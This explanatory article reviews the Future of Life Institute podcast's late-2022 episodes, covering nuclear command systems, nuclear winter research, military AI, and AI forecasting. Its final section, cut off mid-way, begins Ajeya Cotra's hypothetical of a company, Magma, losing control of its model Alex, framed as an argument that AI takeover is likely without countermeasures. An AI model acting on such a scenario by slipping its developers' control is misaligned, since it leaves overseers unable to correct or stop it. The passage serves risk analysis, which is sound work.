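# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in late 2022: Gus Docker's first episodes as host

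## The change of host and the thirteen episodes of October to December 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014. In its podcast description, FLI lists its fields as AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, and its work as grants, public education, and advocacy at the United Nations, in Washington and in Brussels. Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, ranks FLI among the oldest and most prominent organizations concerned with existential risk from AI, and mentions its open letter calling for a pause in AI development and its work on the European Union's AI Act. Filan worked on FLI's grants team in 2021.

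The Future of Life Institute has published a podcast since 2015. By mid-2026 it had released 269 episodes, about 310 hours of audio. The thirteen episodes released between October and December 2022 were the first with Gus Docker as host.

The guests in those months often took for granted ideas such as *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The economist Wim Naudé notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first used the term in 2002. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed most people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one.

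*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that people born centuries from now matter as much as people alive today and could vastly outnumber them, so anything that could prevent those lives deserves far more attention than it gets. People who reject this argument can still want to prevent nuclear war or an AI disaster, since the harm to people alive today would be reason enough.

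*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect, usually given as probabilities by year. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Ajeya Cotra put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold, at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She became Docker's fourth guest a few months later.

### The podcast under Lucas Perry

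Lucas Perry hosted the podcast before Docker, and Ariel Conn had hosted earlier episodes. Perry covered a wide range of subjects. His guests in his last year or so included Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, on unidentified aerial phenomena; Michael Klare, on how the Pentagon sees climate change; and John Prendergast, a former psychology professor, on "non-dual awareness", a state in which the sense of a separate self falls away. In reviews on the institute's website, listeners praise Perry's interviews for their depth.

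The episodes were long and came out irregularly. Between 7 September 2021 and 4 March 2022 the Future of Life Institute released eight, or one every 25 days on average, with nothing at all between early November and late January. Two of the eight were short items about the institute's own projects: a $25 million grants program for AI safety and a contest to imagine the world of 2045. The other six were full interviews:

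- James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute on the world economy
- Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on saving the ozone layer
- Filippa Lentzos on biological risks
- Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind on AI safety
- the philosopher David Chalmers on virtual reality
- Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic, then a new AI company

These six episodes averaged 98 minutes. The last episode of the Perry period, with the Amodeis on 4 March 2022, lasted two hours and one minute.

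### Seven months without an episode

The next episode in the listing came out on 6 October 2022, 216 days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) opens with Docker telling listeners, "I'm the new host and my name is Gus Docker." This dates the handover for the audience, but it is less clear when Perry stopped working on the show and when the institute hired Docker.

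The institute gave the podcast's return little publicity at first. Akhil's *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022), sent to about 24,000 subscribers on 17 October, did not mention it, although two of the new episodes were already out. The only episode in that newsletter was a 2019 interview on climate tipping points. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the return on 11 November, the day after the sixth episode, under the words "The FLI Podcast is back!" It called this a "re-launch" but did not name the new host or explain the break. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) promoted the interviews with Cotra and the economist Robin Hanson but again did not name the host or explain the break.

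The institute appears never to have explained the gap publicly. The July 2021 show notes linked to a vacancy for a podcast producer, so the institute was looking for staff well before Perry's last episode. Any connection between that search and the 2022 gap is guesswork.

### Gus Docker

According to his biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker* page, Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. He is also active in Effective Altruism Denmark, the national branch of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In 2026 he was still the podcast's host and was also its director.

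Docker had already interviewed guests on his own podcast, *Utilitarian*, "from a utilitarian perspective", the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Those interviews covered many of the subjects he later took up at the institute. Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy discussed whether humanity could build a utopia, and how much computing power the brain has. Krister Bykvist, a Stockholm philosopher, discussed how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, talked about what can be learned from human history about how AIs will develop, and Neil Sinhababu talked about world government as a protection against extinction. Docker published an interview with the economist Bryan Caplan on 22 February 2022, and followed it with a shorter one on the war in Ukraine that dealt partly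 with how to avoid a nuclear exchange.

One guest from Docker's earlier show, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also appeared on the new one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New 3 hour podcast with Anders Sandberg about Grand Futures*, describes their earlier conversation about how large a civilization could become if it stayed on Earth or spread through space, and about "exploratory engineering", the study of what physics would allow people to build but nobody can build yet. Sandberg discussed both subjects again with Docker on 22 December 2022.

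### The thirteen episodes

Seven guests appeared over the thirteen weeks, ending with Sandberg in December. Philip Reiner, who previously worked at the White House and the Pentagon, runs the Institute for Security and Technology. Brian Toon, a physicist at the University of Colorado, and Alan Robock, a meteorologist at Rutgers University, have studied the climate effects of nuclear war since the 1980s. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Hanson teaches at George Mason University, and Vincent Boulanin works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

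| Date (2022) | Guest | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Philip Reiner | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders order, or prevent, the use of nuclear weapons | 47 min |
| 13 October | Brian Toon | Nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke from burning cities), asteroids and volcanoes | 49 min |
| 20 October | Alan Robock | Nuclear winter, famine and geoengineering | 41 min |
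| 27 October | Ajeya Cotra | Forecasting transformative AI | 47 min |
| 3 November | Ajeya Cotra | How AI could cause a catastrophe | 54 min |
| 10 November | Ajeya Cotra | Thinking clearly while the world changes faster and faster | 44 min |
| 17 November | Robin Hanson | "Grabby" aliens: civilizations that expand and visibly change the space they occupy | 59 min |
| 24 November | Robin Hanson | Methods and measures for forecasting AI | 51 min |
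| 1 December | Vincent Boulanin | Dangers of AI in nuclear weapons systems | 44 min |
| 8 December | Vincent Boulanin | Military uses of AI, including nuclear ones | 48 min |
| 15 December | Anders Sandberg | ChatGPT and the future of AI | 58 min |
| 22 December | Anders Sandberg | How big the future could be, and the limits of physics | 62 min |
| 29 December | Anders Sandberg | The value of the future | 49 min |

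The institute's episode pages confirm eleven of these dates. The other two, 3 November and 29 December, come from podcast directories. The lengths are for the audio versions, and at least one video is longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) runs about seven minutes longer on video, according to the timestamps on its page.

An episode now came out every Thursday, and the average length was 50 minutes. Introductions were shorter too, with Docker talking for about one minute or less before the first question, where Perry had usually taken two to three. Episodes came out so much more often that listeners still got more to hear than before. The thirteen episodes total 653 minutes over twelve weeks, compared with 643 minutes for the eight episodes that Perry's show had spread over about twenty-five weeks.

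Docker's episodes were shorter, but the total time he gave each guest suggests that the interviews had not become shallower. Sandberg had 169 minutes in all, Cotra 145, Hanson 110 and Boulanin 92. The average over all seven guests was 93 minutes, close to the 98 minutes of Perry's full interviews. Docker mainly changed how the interviews were presented. He divided most guests' interviews into two or three parts, each with its own subject and title, and usually ended a part by announcing the next. The three guests who came for a single episode (Reiner, Toon and Robock) all talked about nuclear war, and they did get much less time than a typical guest of Perry's.

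### How far the show turned to AI

The record supports only a weak version of the claim that the podcast turned to AI during these months. Readers who know what followed may assume that it did, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the ninth episode.

Five of the thirteen episodes are about nuclear weapons: those with Reiner, Toon and Robock, and both of Boulanin's. Boulanin's two are also among the six episodes about AI, along with Cotra's first two, Hanson's second and Sandberg's first. These six make up 46% of the running time, or 53% with Cotra's third episode, in which AI comes up as a possible cause of accelerating change. Neither figure includes the roughly nine minutes on AI in nuclear command in Reiner's interview.

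Three of the last eight episodes of the Perry period were about AI (the interviews with Shah and the Amodeis, and the announcement of the safety grants), and they took up 39% of the time. So AI's share probably rose, but the samples are so small that one more interview in either period would change the comparison a lot.

AI had been a regular subject of the podcast for years. Kumar (2018), in *FLI October, 2018 Newsletter*, listed an interview with the philosopher Peter Singer under a separate series title, "AI Alignment Podcast". Conn had already hosted an episode for the Future of Life Institute on AI and nuclear weapons. It covered automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which Boulanin discussed again on 8 December. At least three of Docker's seven guests had been on the podcast before. Hanson had discussed *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of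 emulated human minds, and the other two appeared together in the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016).

A clearer change was the narrower range of subjects. All thirteen episodes are about nuclear war, AI or the long-term future. No episode was devoted to biotechnology or climate change, two of the institute's four fields, although the climate scientists Toon and Robock both discussed geoengineering. There were also no interviews like Perry's on virtual reality or the world economy. The podcast began to concentrate much more heavily on AI with its guests of early 2023.

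Docker may have begun with three weeks on nuclear war because the institute was campaigning on the subject at the time. On 6 August 2022, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, it had given its annual award to the people who discovered and publicized nuclear winter. In the autumn it offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, including how much of a city would burn and how the smoke would affect the climate, with first applications due on 15 November. In October, as Russia's war in Ukraine brought talk of nuclear strikes into everyday news coverage, it launched an open letter against nuclear escalation. Toon and Robock, who study the questions the grants were meant to answer, appeared about a month before the deadline, and Reiner's interview ended with Ukraine, but there is no direct evidence that the institute chose the guests to match the campaign.

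## Nuclear war: command systems, nuclear winter and military AI

Russia's war in Ukraine was seven months old when Docker's first episode came out. Soon after the invasion, Vladimir Putin had announced that he was putting Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. In the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Robock on Nuclear Winter, Famine, and Geoengineering* (2022), Robock called this "just words" because nobody had seen anything change in Russia, though the announcement still shocked people. When Reiner spoke to Docker, Russia was holding referendums in occupied Ukrainian territory in order to annex it. Reiner warned that Moscow could then treat an attack on that land as an attack on Russia and threaten a nuclear response.

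Reiner doubted that a small nuclear strike on Ukraine would force NATO to respond with nuclear weapons, and he thought Washington's messages were at least reaching Moscow. Robock feared that a battlefield commander would respond in kind and the war would escalate. Neither had much evidence, and Reiner admitted that nobody has lived through such an escalation.

### Command systems and the minutes for a decision

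NC3 has two conflicting jobs: letting leaders use nuclear weapons, even after an enemy has struck first, and preventing any other use. Most of the work does not involve launching weapons. Reiner (2025), in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, lists five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision making, force direction and force management.

The American version has more than 200 subsystems, and its architecture dates back to the early 1950s. Manufacturers no longer make some of the components. According to Reiner, even a commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, has said publicly that he does not really understand how it all works. Replacing old parts with digital ones gives attackers new ways in, and Reiner had heard a commander suggest that some parts might have to go back to analog. Pakistan sees an imminent threat from India, so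 it may digitize quickly and accept the added vulnerabilities.

Speed matters because the warning time is short. Reiner recalled a former US national security adviser who said he had three minutes to work out what a warning meant before taking it to the president, who then had four. That was decades ago, and Reiner thinks the time has shrunk. Robock blamed land-based missiles for part of the pressure. Russia knows where they are, so a president who believes an attack is coming must launch them within tens of minutes or lose them. Robock would take them off high alert and then scrap them, because missiles on submarines don't have to be launched so quickly.

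Reiner described the wider problem as a *security dilemma*, in which a state tries to make itself safer, its rivals respond, and everyone ends up less safe. His example was Russia's planned nuclear torpedo, an autonomous weapon that could lie off the American coast. Russia wants it because it feels technologically behind, but the United States will then work to remove the threat, which probably leaves Russia worse off.

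Reiner argued that better command systems ease this race. A state that trusts its systems to work after an attack does not need to fire early, and it does not need thousands of spare weapons in case some orders fail to get through. He said reliable NC3 helped make possible the deep cuts at the end of the Cold War.

The logic is sound for a country that only wants to retaliate, but a system that can keep fighting after an attack could also help a state that wants to strike first. The history is weaker evidence, because the rivalry was ending at the same time, and Robock partly credited nuclear winter research with ending the same arms race. Docker asked whether states could improve safety without adding capability, and Reiner thought they could, since Washington and Moscow had once discussed which developments each would avoid.

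### CATALINK

Reiner's institute has proposed CATALINK, a hotline that would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states during a crisis. Existing hotlines each link two countries. Reiner pointed out that a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine would involve the United States, Britain, France and almost certainly China, whose leaders had no secure way to talk as a group, although the messaging app Signal lets ordinary users do so.

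The design has three parts:

- The Puck is the device a leader would use. It sends only text, because every added feature gives an attacker something else to break. Its code is public, and the team wants to use formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof, to show that it does what it should. Each state would choose its own hardware, so no leader would have to trust a rival's chips.
- The Broker connects the Puck to whatever network is working, such as a satellite or mobile phone link.
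- ROCCS, the Resilient Omni-Frequency Crisis Communications System, is the fallback for when an attack has destroyed everything else. It is a *mesh network*, in which many wireless devices pass a message along from one to the next and route around any that fail.

The mesh network is the hardest part to build, although the principle is well established. Participants in a technical workshop recalled that mesh networks had helped emergency workers in lower Manhattan after the September 11 attacks knocked out the main communications there (Steins 2025, *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*).

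The Institute for Security and Technology launched CATALINK in 2019 and in 2026 was still calling it a blueprint. Switzerland and Germany fund it. In February 2026 the institute ran a crisis exercise in Geneva that involved four fictional nuclear powers and began with damage to undersea cables. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that players were increasingly unable to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. This supports the case for a backup channel, though the findings are preliminary and come from the organization that wants to build one.

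Reiner said in 2022 that the obstacle was more political than technical, and little since then suggests otherwise. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and Reiner complained that China "won't pick up the phone". David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, similarly told the Geneva participants that even the most resilient link fails if one side hesitates to respond.

Diplomats seem more interested in crisis communication channels than they were. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) describes a joint statement from 50 countries that praised these channels at a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The conference ended in May 2026 with no agreement. By then New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired without a successor.

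### AI in nuclear command

At the end of Reiner's episode, Docker promised one on AI in nuclear command for the following week. He released Toon's interview instead, and the promised episode, with Boulanin, came out on 1 December. Reiner had already covered much of the subject.

Reiner said command systems have used a form of AI since about the 1970s, for jobs such as signal processing that few people would now call AI. The newer question is where to allow machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following written rules. Public debate tends to focus on machines that launch missiles. A 2019 article urged the United States to build a "dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. Reiner saw no sign that the United States was moving toward one, but he was less sure about Russia and China. He thought a fair number of the 200 subsystems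 could benefit from machine learning in less dramatic ways.

He sorted the risks into three levels. At the tactical level, an attacker might tamper with a model so that it gives false information, and the system is so complex that nobody may notice. At the operational level, signal, decision and action follow each other so closely that people have no time to stop an error before it spreads. At the strategic level, deterrence depends on each side trusting that the other's systems will work as intended, and an unreliable or opaque AI weakens that trust even if it never fails. Docker added that engineers were already finding it extremely difficult to reduce the error rate of self-driving cars, and that the rate for these systems would have to be far lower.

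In 2022 Reiner called the extent of AI adoption "very much opaque". In February 2025 he told an audience of AI researchers that it was happening. The head of Strategic Command had said publicly that AI would enhance decision making and the command was exploring every available technology to modernize NC3. *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, September 2026) examines the same question for all nine nuclear-armed states.

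Boulanin's two episodes covered this ground in more detail, but the institute has published a list of topics for each and no transcript, so his own arguments are only in the recordings. The Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2022) begins with *strategic stability*, which usually means that no nuclear power can gain by striking first. Stability depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Submarines are the safest place to keep this capability because they are hard to find.

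The episode spends nearly ten minutes on the remote sensing of submarines, longer than on any other topic. If AI could detect submarines' faint traces in huge amounts of sensor data, states would have a reason to use their submarine-based weapons early, whereas now they can wait. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discusses the extreme case, in which AI helps one state locate and destroy all of another's nuclear weapons. The danger could begin well before AI makes that possible, because a government only has to fear that its submarines are no longer safe.

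AI might also help. Boulanin discussed this possibility for over seven minutes. A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes the usual argument, while calling it a minority view. The argument is that algorithms process information faster than people, so they could improve early warning of an attack. An adviser has three minutes, so even a few more would help a lot.

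Boulanin distinguished accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody meant to do, such as a launch after a false alarm from a faulty sensor. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts deliberately but misjudges the effect. A navy using AI to hunt another country's attack submarines might come so close to the ones carrying nuclear missiles that the country believes a first strike has begun. Better software may prevent the accident, but it would do little to prevent the misjudgment and could make the hunt more alarming.

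The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the machine's recommendation. This is the longest topic in the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed by automation bias. Robock's story about Stanislav Petrov best shows why the safeguard can work. Petrov was the duty officer when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and he had orders to pass the warning up. He had helped build the system, thought the reading looked odd, and could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had picked up reflections from clouds.

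Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and was willing to act on it. An officer who has watched an AI be right a thousand times, and who sees only the information it selects, may lack both the reason and the willingness, and a three-minute limit makes this worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may fade as people gain experience with AI. It also argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If so, the risks are greatest in states that doubt their second strike. This fits Reiner's account of the Russian torpedo and strengthens his case for reliable command systems.

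In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision itself, which partly answers Reiner's doubt about China. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is legally binding. Both leave room for AI to sort the warnings and draw up the options that a human then approves.

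### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the early 1980s Toon was at NASA, working out how an asteroid impact could have killed the dinosaurs. After he gave a talk on it, someone in the audience asked about nuclear weapons. He and his colleague Richard Turco first suspected the dust from the explosions, then turned to smoke after reading a paper on fires by Paul Crutzen and John Birks. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) dates the public debate from the 1983 article that Turco and Toon published in *Science* with Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. According to Robock, the name "nuclear winter" was partly meant to get around a NASA laboratory director who feared for the lab's funding if headquarters saw it working on nuclear war.

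In the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022), Toon explains how nuclear explosions can lead to nuclear winter. A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash that starts fires over a wide area. In Hiroshima, the fire released about a thousand times as much energy as the bomb. Large fires create their own thunderstorms, which can carry smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. The sun heats the black soot, which warms the air around it and makes the smoke rise further, to about 80 kilometers in some models. The smoke covers the Northern Hemisphere within a couple of weeks and reaches Antarctica within a month. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier for years, and crops fail.

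Nobody can test nuclear winter directly, so researchers look for natural parallels. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world enough to bring snow to New England in the summer of 1816, and famine followed on several continents. Forest fires are a closer match. Smoke from a large fire in British Columbia in 2017 entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometers, and within weeks the sun had lifted it to between 20 and 30 kilometers. Satellites tracked it for about a year. This is good evidence that smoke can rise and persist once it reaches the stratosphere, but it does not show how much smoke from a burning city would get that high.

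The amount of soot makes an enormous difference:

| Event | Soot in the stratosphere (million tons) | Effect, according to Toon or Robock |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian forest fire, 2017 | About 0.15, from Toon's ratio | Only specialists notice |
| India-Pakistan war, Robock's case | 5 | Colder than the Little Ice Age |
| India-Pakistan war, Toon's range | 5 to 50 | Temperatures could fall below ice-age levels |
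| US-Russia war | 150 | Frost every day in Iowa and Ukraine for a couple of years |
| Asteroid, 66 million years ago | 15,000 | Extinction of 75% of known species |

Robock's lower figure comes from an older scenario, simulated in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007), in which each country drops 50 bombs the size of the one that destroyed Hiroshima. This was calculated to produce a little over 6 million tons of smoke, which Robock rounded down to 5. Strictly speaking, the result is not a nuclear winter, because summer temperatures stay above freezing. Toon's range allows for bigger arsenals. He estimated that each country had about 150 weapons in 2022 and would have perhaps 300 by the end of the decade. Nobody outside those countries knows how powerful the weapons are.

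Toon estimated that the bombs in such a war would kill 50 to 150 million people in India and Pakistan, and that one to three billion people would die in total. By his estimates, hunger would kill roughly twenty times as many people as the explosions, most of them in countries where no bombs fell. The world stores about 60 days of grain. Robock's group assumes that food trade would stop because governments would keep their own supplies, and he pointed out that India had halted wheat exports that year after a drought.

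Some of the spoken figures are best treated as approximate. Toon said that one American submarine, with about 90 warheads of at least 100 kilotons each, carries a thousand times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ninety warheads of 100 kilotons total 9,000 kilotons, or 600 times the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons. A thousand times would require an average of about 167 kilotons per warhead, which is possible if some are larger but does not follow from the numbers he gave.

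### Whether to prepare

Docker asked Robock how people could prepare for a nuclear winter, and Robock answered, "I think that's a terrible idea." He and Toon argue that a country that launched a large nuclear attack would starve in the resulting cold even if its enemy never fired back, which they call *self-assured destruction*. Robock reasons that if leaders believed their people could live on stored potatoes and mushrooms, they would have less to fear, and nuclear war would become more likely.

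Docker replied that the world should use every diplomatic means to prevent the war and also prepare in case diplomacy fails. Robock did not give way, and when Docker raised geoengineering, he described a theoretical scheme to stockpile short-lived greenhouse gases and release them to warm the planet. Nobody has invented such gases, and they might cost trillions of dollars. Robock also objected to them on the same grounds as the food. Toon had more practical doubts. He said that most people would starve within months, before anyone could set up new ways to grow food, and that taxpayers would get tired of paying for huge reserves they hoped never to use.

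Docker's argument is more convincing. Robock's position depends on fear of nuclear winter restraining leaders today, yet he complained in the same interview that people "just ignore that" when they talk about deterrence. Most of the deaths would also be in countries without nuclear weapons, and a food reserve in Brazil or Nigeria seems unlikely to tempt anyone in Moscow or Washington to attack. Robock's objection is stronger when applied to a nuclear power that prepares to feed only its own population. Neither of them offered evidence on how much preparation changes the odds of nuclear war.

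### How much smoke, and how high

Robock told Docker that the climate side of the theory was solid. His team had rerun the US-Russia case on a newer, more detailed model and got almost the same result as 15 years earlier. "The fundamental question is still how much smoke," he said. His critics agree that the uncertainty is about the amount of smoke, but they draw a very different conclusion from it.

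The main challenge comes from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues simulated the fires in Robock's India-Pakistan scenario. They got about 3.7 million tons of soot, fairly close to Robock's 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, where rain would soon remove it. When they placed 5 million tons at 9 to 13 kilometers, their model produced a climate much like the one in the earlier studies. So the two groups disagree mainly about the fires and how high they send the smoke.

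Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos simulation had never produced a *firestorm*, a fire so intense that it pulls in air from all sides and drives a tall column of smoke upward. The Los Alamos group then ran two cases with enough fuel for a firestorm and still found little extra smoke at high altitude. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, also modeled individual fire plumes and fed the soot into a global model. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places Livermore between the other two groups because its scientists took no position on how likely firestorms are but saw a significant chance of soot rising high if they form. The commenter also notes that Los Alamos looked only at fission-scale weapons,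 so its result is a poor guide to a US-Russia war fought with much larger weapons.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that university scientists mostly find severe cooling while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly do not, and argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would discredit. When a Los Alamos scientist suggested that other nations are less guided by science than the United States, Ross countered that Gorbachev had taken nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. Motives don't settle how high the smoke would rise, and those of Toon and Robock can be questioned too, since both want to abolish nuclear weapons. Robock remarked that in the 1980s you could predict a scientist's result from his politics.

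The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, largely avoids choosing a side. The committee did no new modeling. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine and is especially large for the fires and their emissions. Past urban fires may be poor guides to how modern cities would burn, and researchers know little about how much flammable material those cities contain. The committee also criticized studies that assume a starting height for the smoke, and some that assume a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. It proposed four standard scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked US agencies to have different groups model the same cases and compare results.

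That would be the most useful next step, because the groups have so far used different fuels, fires and weapons. Until someone does it, Toon's figure of one to three billion deaths is best read as an estimate of what happens if the smoke rises, and how likely that is remains uncertain. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to publish a second review in 2027, the UN's first study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it.

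## Ajeya Cotra and Robin Hanson on when AI would transform the world, and how it could go wrong

The world economy grew roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% a year after it. Today it grows 2 to 3% a year. Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, could bring another tenfold jump, to 20 or 30% a year. An economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about three years at 25%.

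The definition concerns what AI could do. In the Future of Life Institute episode of 27 October, Cotra asked when AI would be able to speed up growth that much if its makers sold it wherever it was profitable. If they used it for military advantage instead, much of the extra growth would never appear. This makes the forecast harder to check, because ordinary growth figures would not refute it.

Some economic historians see a few separate shifts, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and AI could bring another. Others see growth speeding up fairly smoothly for most of history, with the industrial revolution as an unusually fast stretch. David Roodman and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy have made forecasts by extending such patterns, which requires almost no information about AI.

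### Laplace's rule

Cotra also described a very simple forecast based on a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, you pretend you have seen it happen once and fail to happen once, then add the real observations.

AI research had gone on for about 70 years without producing transformative AI, so the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing for N more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 and so on, which simplifies to 71/(N+71). The chance of success within N years is therefore N/(N+71), or 22% for 20 years and 50% for about 70. Counting only the last 50 years of research raises the 20-year chance to 28%.

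Cotra compared this to the reasoning of someone in a cave who learns once a year that transformative AI still does not exist. The rule is still a useful check on more complicated models. For the 30 years from 2020 to 2050, it gives a 30% chance of transformative AI, while Cotra's own model gave 50%. Detailed evidence about AI could plausibly justify a difference of that size.

### Biological anchors

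Her 2020 report used a method called biological anchors, which works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain runs on. Carlsmith's answer was about 10^15 simple operations per second, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Evolution favored brains that save energy, so engineers may struggle to get the same abilities from much less computation.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made forecasts from the brain's computing power decades earlier, but they more or less assumed that people would write the software by hand. Cotra assumed that developers would use machine learning.
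3. Project how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising spending.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The second step is the hardest. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations, about ten times what OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. But machine learning needs far more examples than a person does, and nobody knew how many more. Cotra considered a range of possible amounts of computation, and the largest came close to all the computation involved in the brain's evolution.

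The report gave a 50% chance that enough computation would be available by 2050. In principle, this date was closer to an upper bound than a median, since researchers might find a method that needed less computation. Cotra treated it as a median anyway, because forecasts like this are often too simple and earlier forecasters had expected AI too soon.

### Why 2050 became 2040

By the time of the interview, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2040, mostly because she now required less of such a system. She had previously assumed it would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Training a model to do that is expensive because it might have to work on an unfamiliar problem for hours before anyone could tell whether it had learned anything. If the model needs the same number of feedback signals either way, getting one an hour instead of one a second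 makes training cost 3,600 times as much.

Software engineering avoids much of this cost. Programmers can quickly test whether code works, and models have a lot of code to learn from. Even a model that learned slowly could be very useful if it had memorized far more than any programmer.

It could also speed up AI research itself. If transformative AI were ten years of research away, tools that made research ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. But this holds only if every part of the research speeds up, and better programmers don't shorten the wait for computer time to run experiments.

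The other change was that Cotra now expected early AI products to attract investment, which would pay for more researchers and speed up the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The 2020 report had treated these trends as separate.

Docker asked whether slow experiments and regulators would hold AI back. Cotra expected AI to have its first big effects in lightly regulated work such as programming and trading. She thought simulations would reduce the number of physical experiments and AI engineers would design better robots, so she did not expect the physical economy to lag by more than ten years.

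She was less sure about data. Developers had already used much of the text on the internet, and she named a data shortage as one of the few things that could badly upset her forecast. But a company spending a billion dollars on training could afford to pay scientists and programmers to write new material. Models can also produce their own data in fields with clear rules, by playing chess against themselves or proving theorems.

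Docker then mentioned a survey by Katja Grace of about 700 machine learning researchers, which gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than human workers by 2059. Cotra did not think the respondents had thought very hard about the question. Their answers for particular tasks, such as mathematical research, were later than 2059, although "every task" includes those tasks. Different but overlapping groups answered the two kinds of question, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the wording affected the date.

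Researchers had also underestimated recent progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, had asked researchers and professional forecasters when AI would score 50% on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. Their middle estimate was around 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022. By June 2023, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, the best scores were 69.6% in mathematics and 86.4% in general knowledge.

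### Alex and Magma

Cotra's second episode, on 3 November, was about how such an AI could cause a catastrophe. She told the Future of Life Institute audience about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex and loses control of it. The scenario comes from her July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions:

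- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can.
- A training method that Cotra calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" is enough to produce an AI that can do science on its own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra made the assumptions about racing and safety to see where they would lead, without claiming they were true. She also expected AI to develop more gradually than in the story, with more division of labor among models.

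Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which Alex tries tasks such as writing software or giving business advice, people or automatic tests score the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies already used all these techniques in 2022. Alex differs from models of that time mainly in its size and the difficulty of its tasks.

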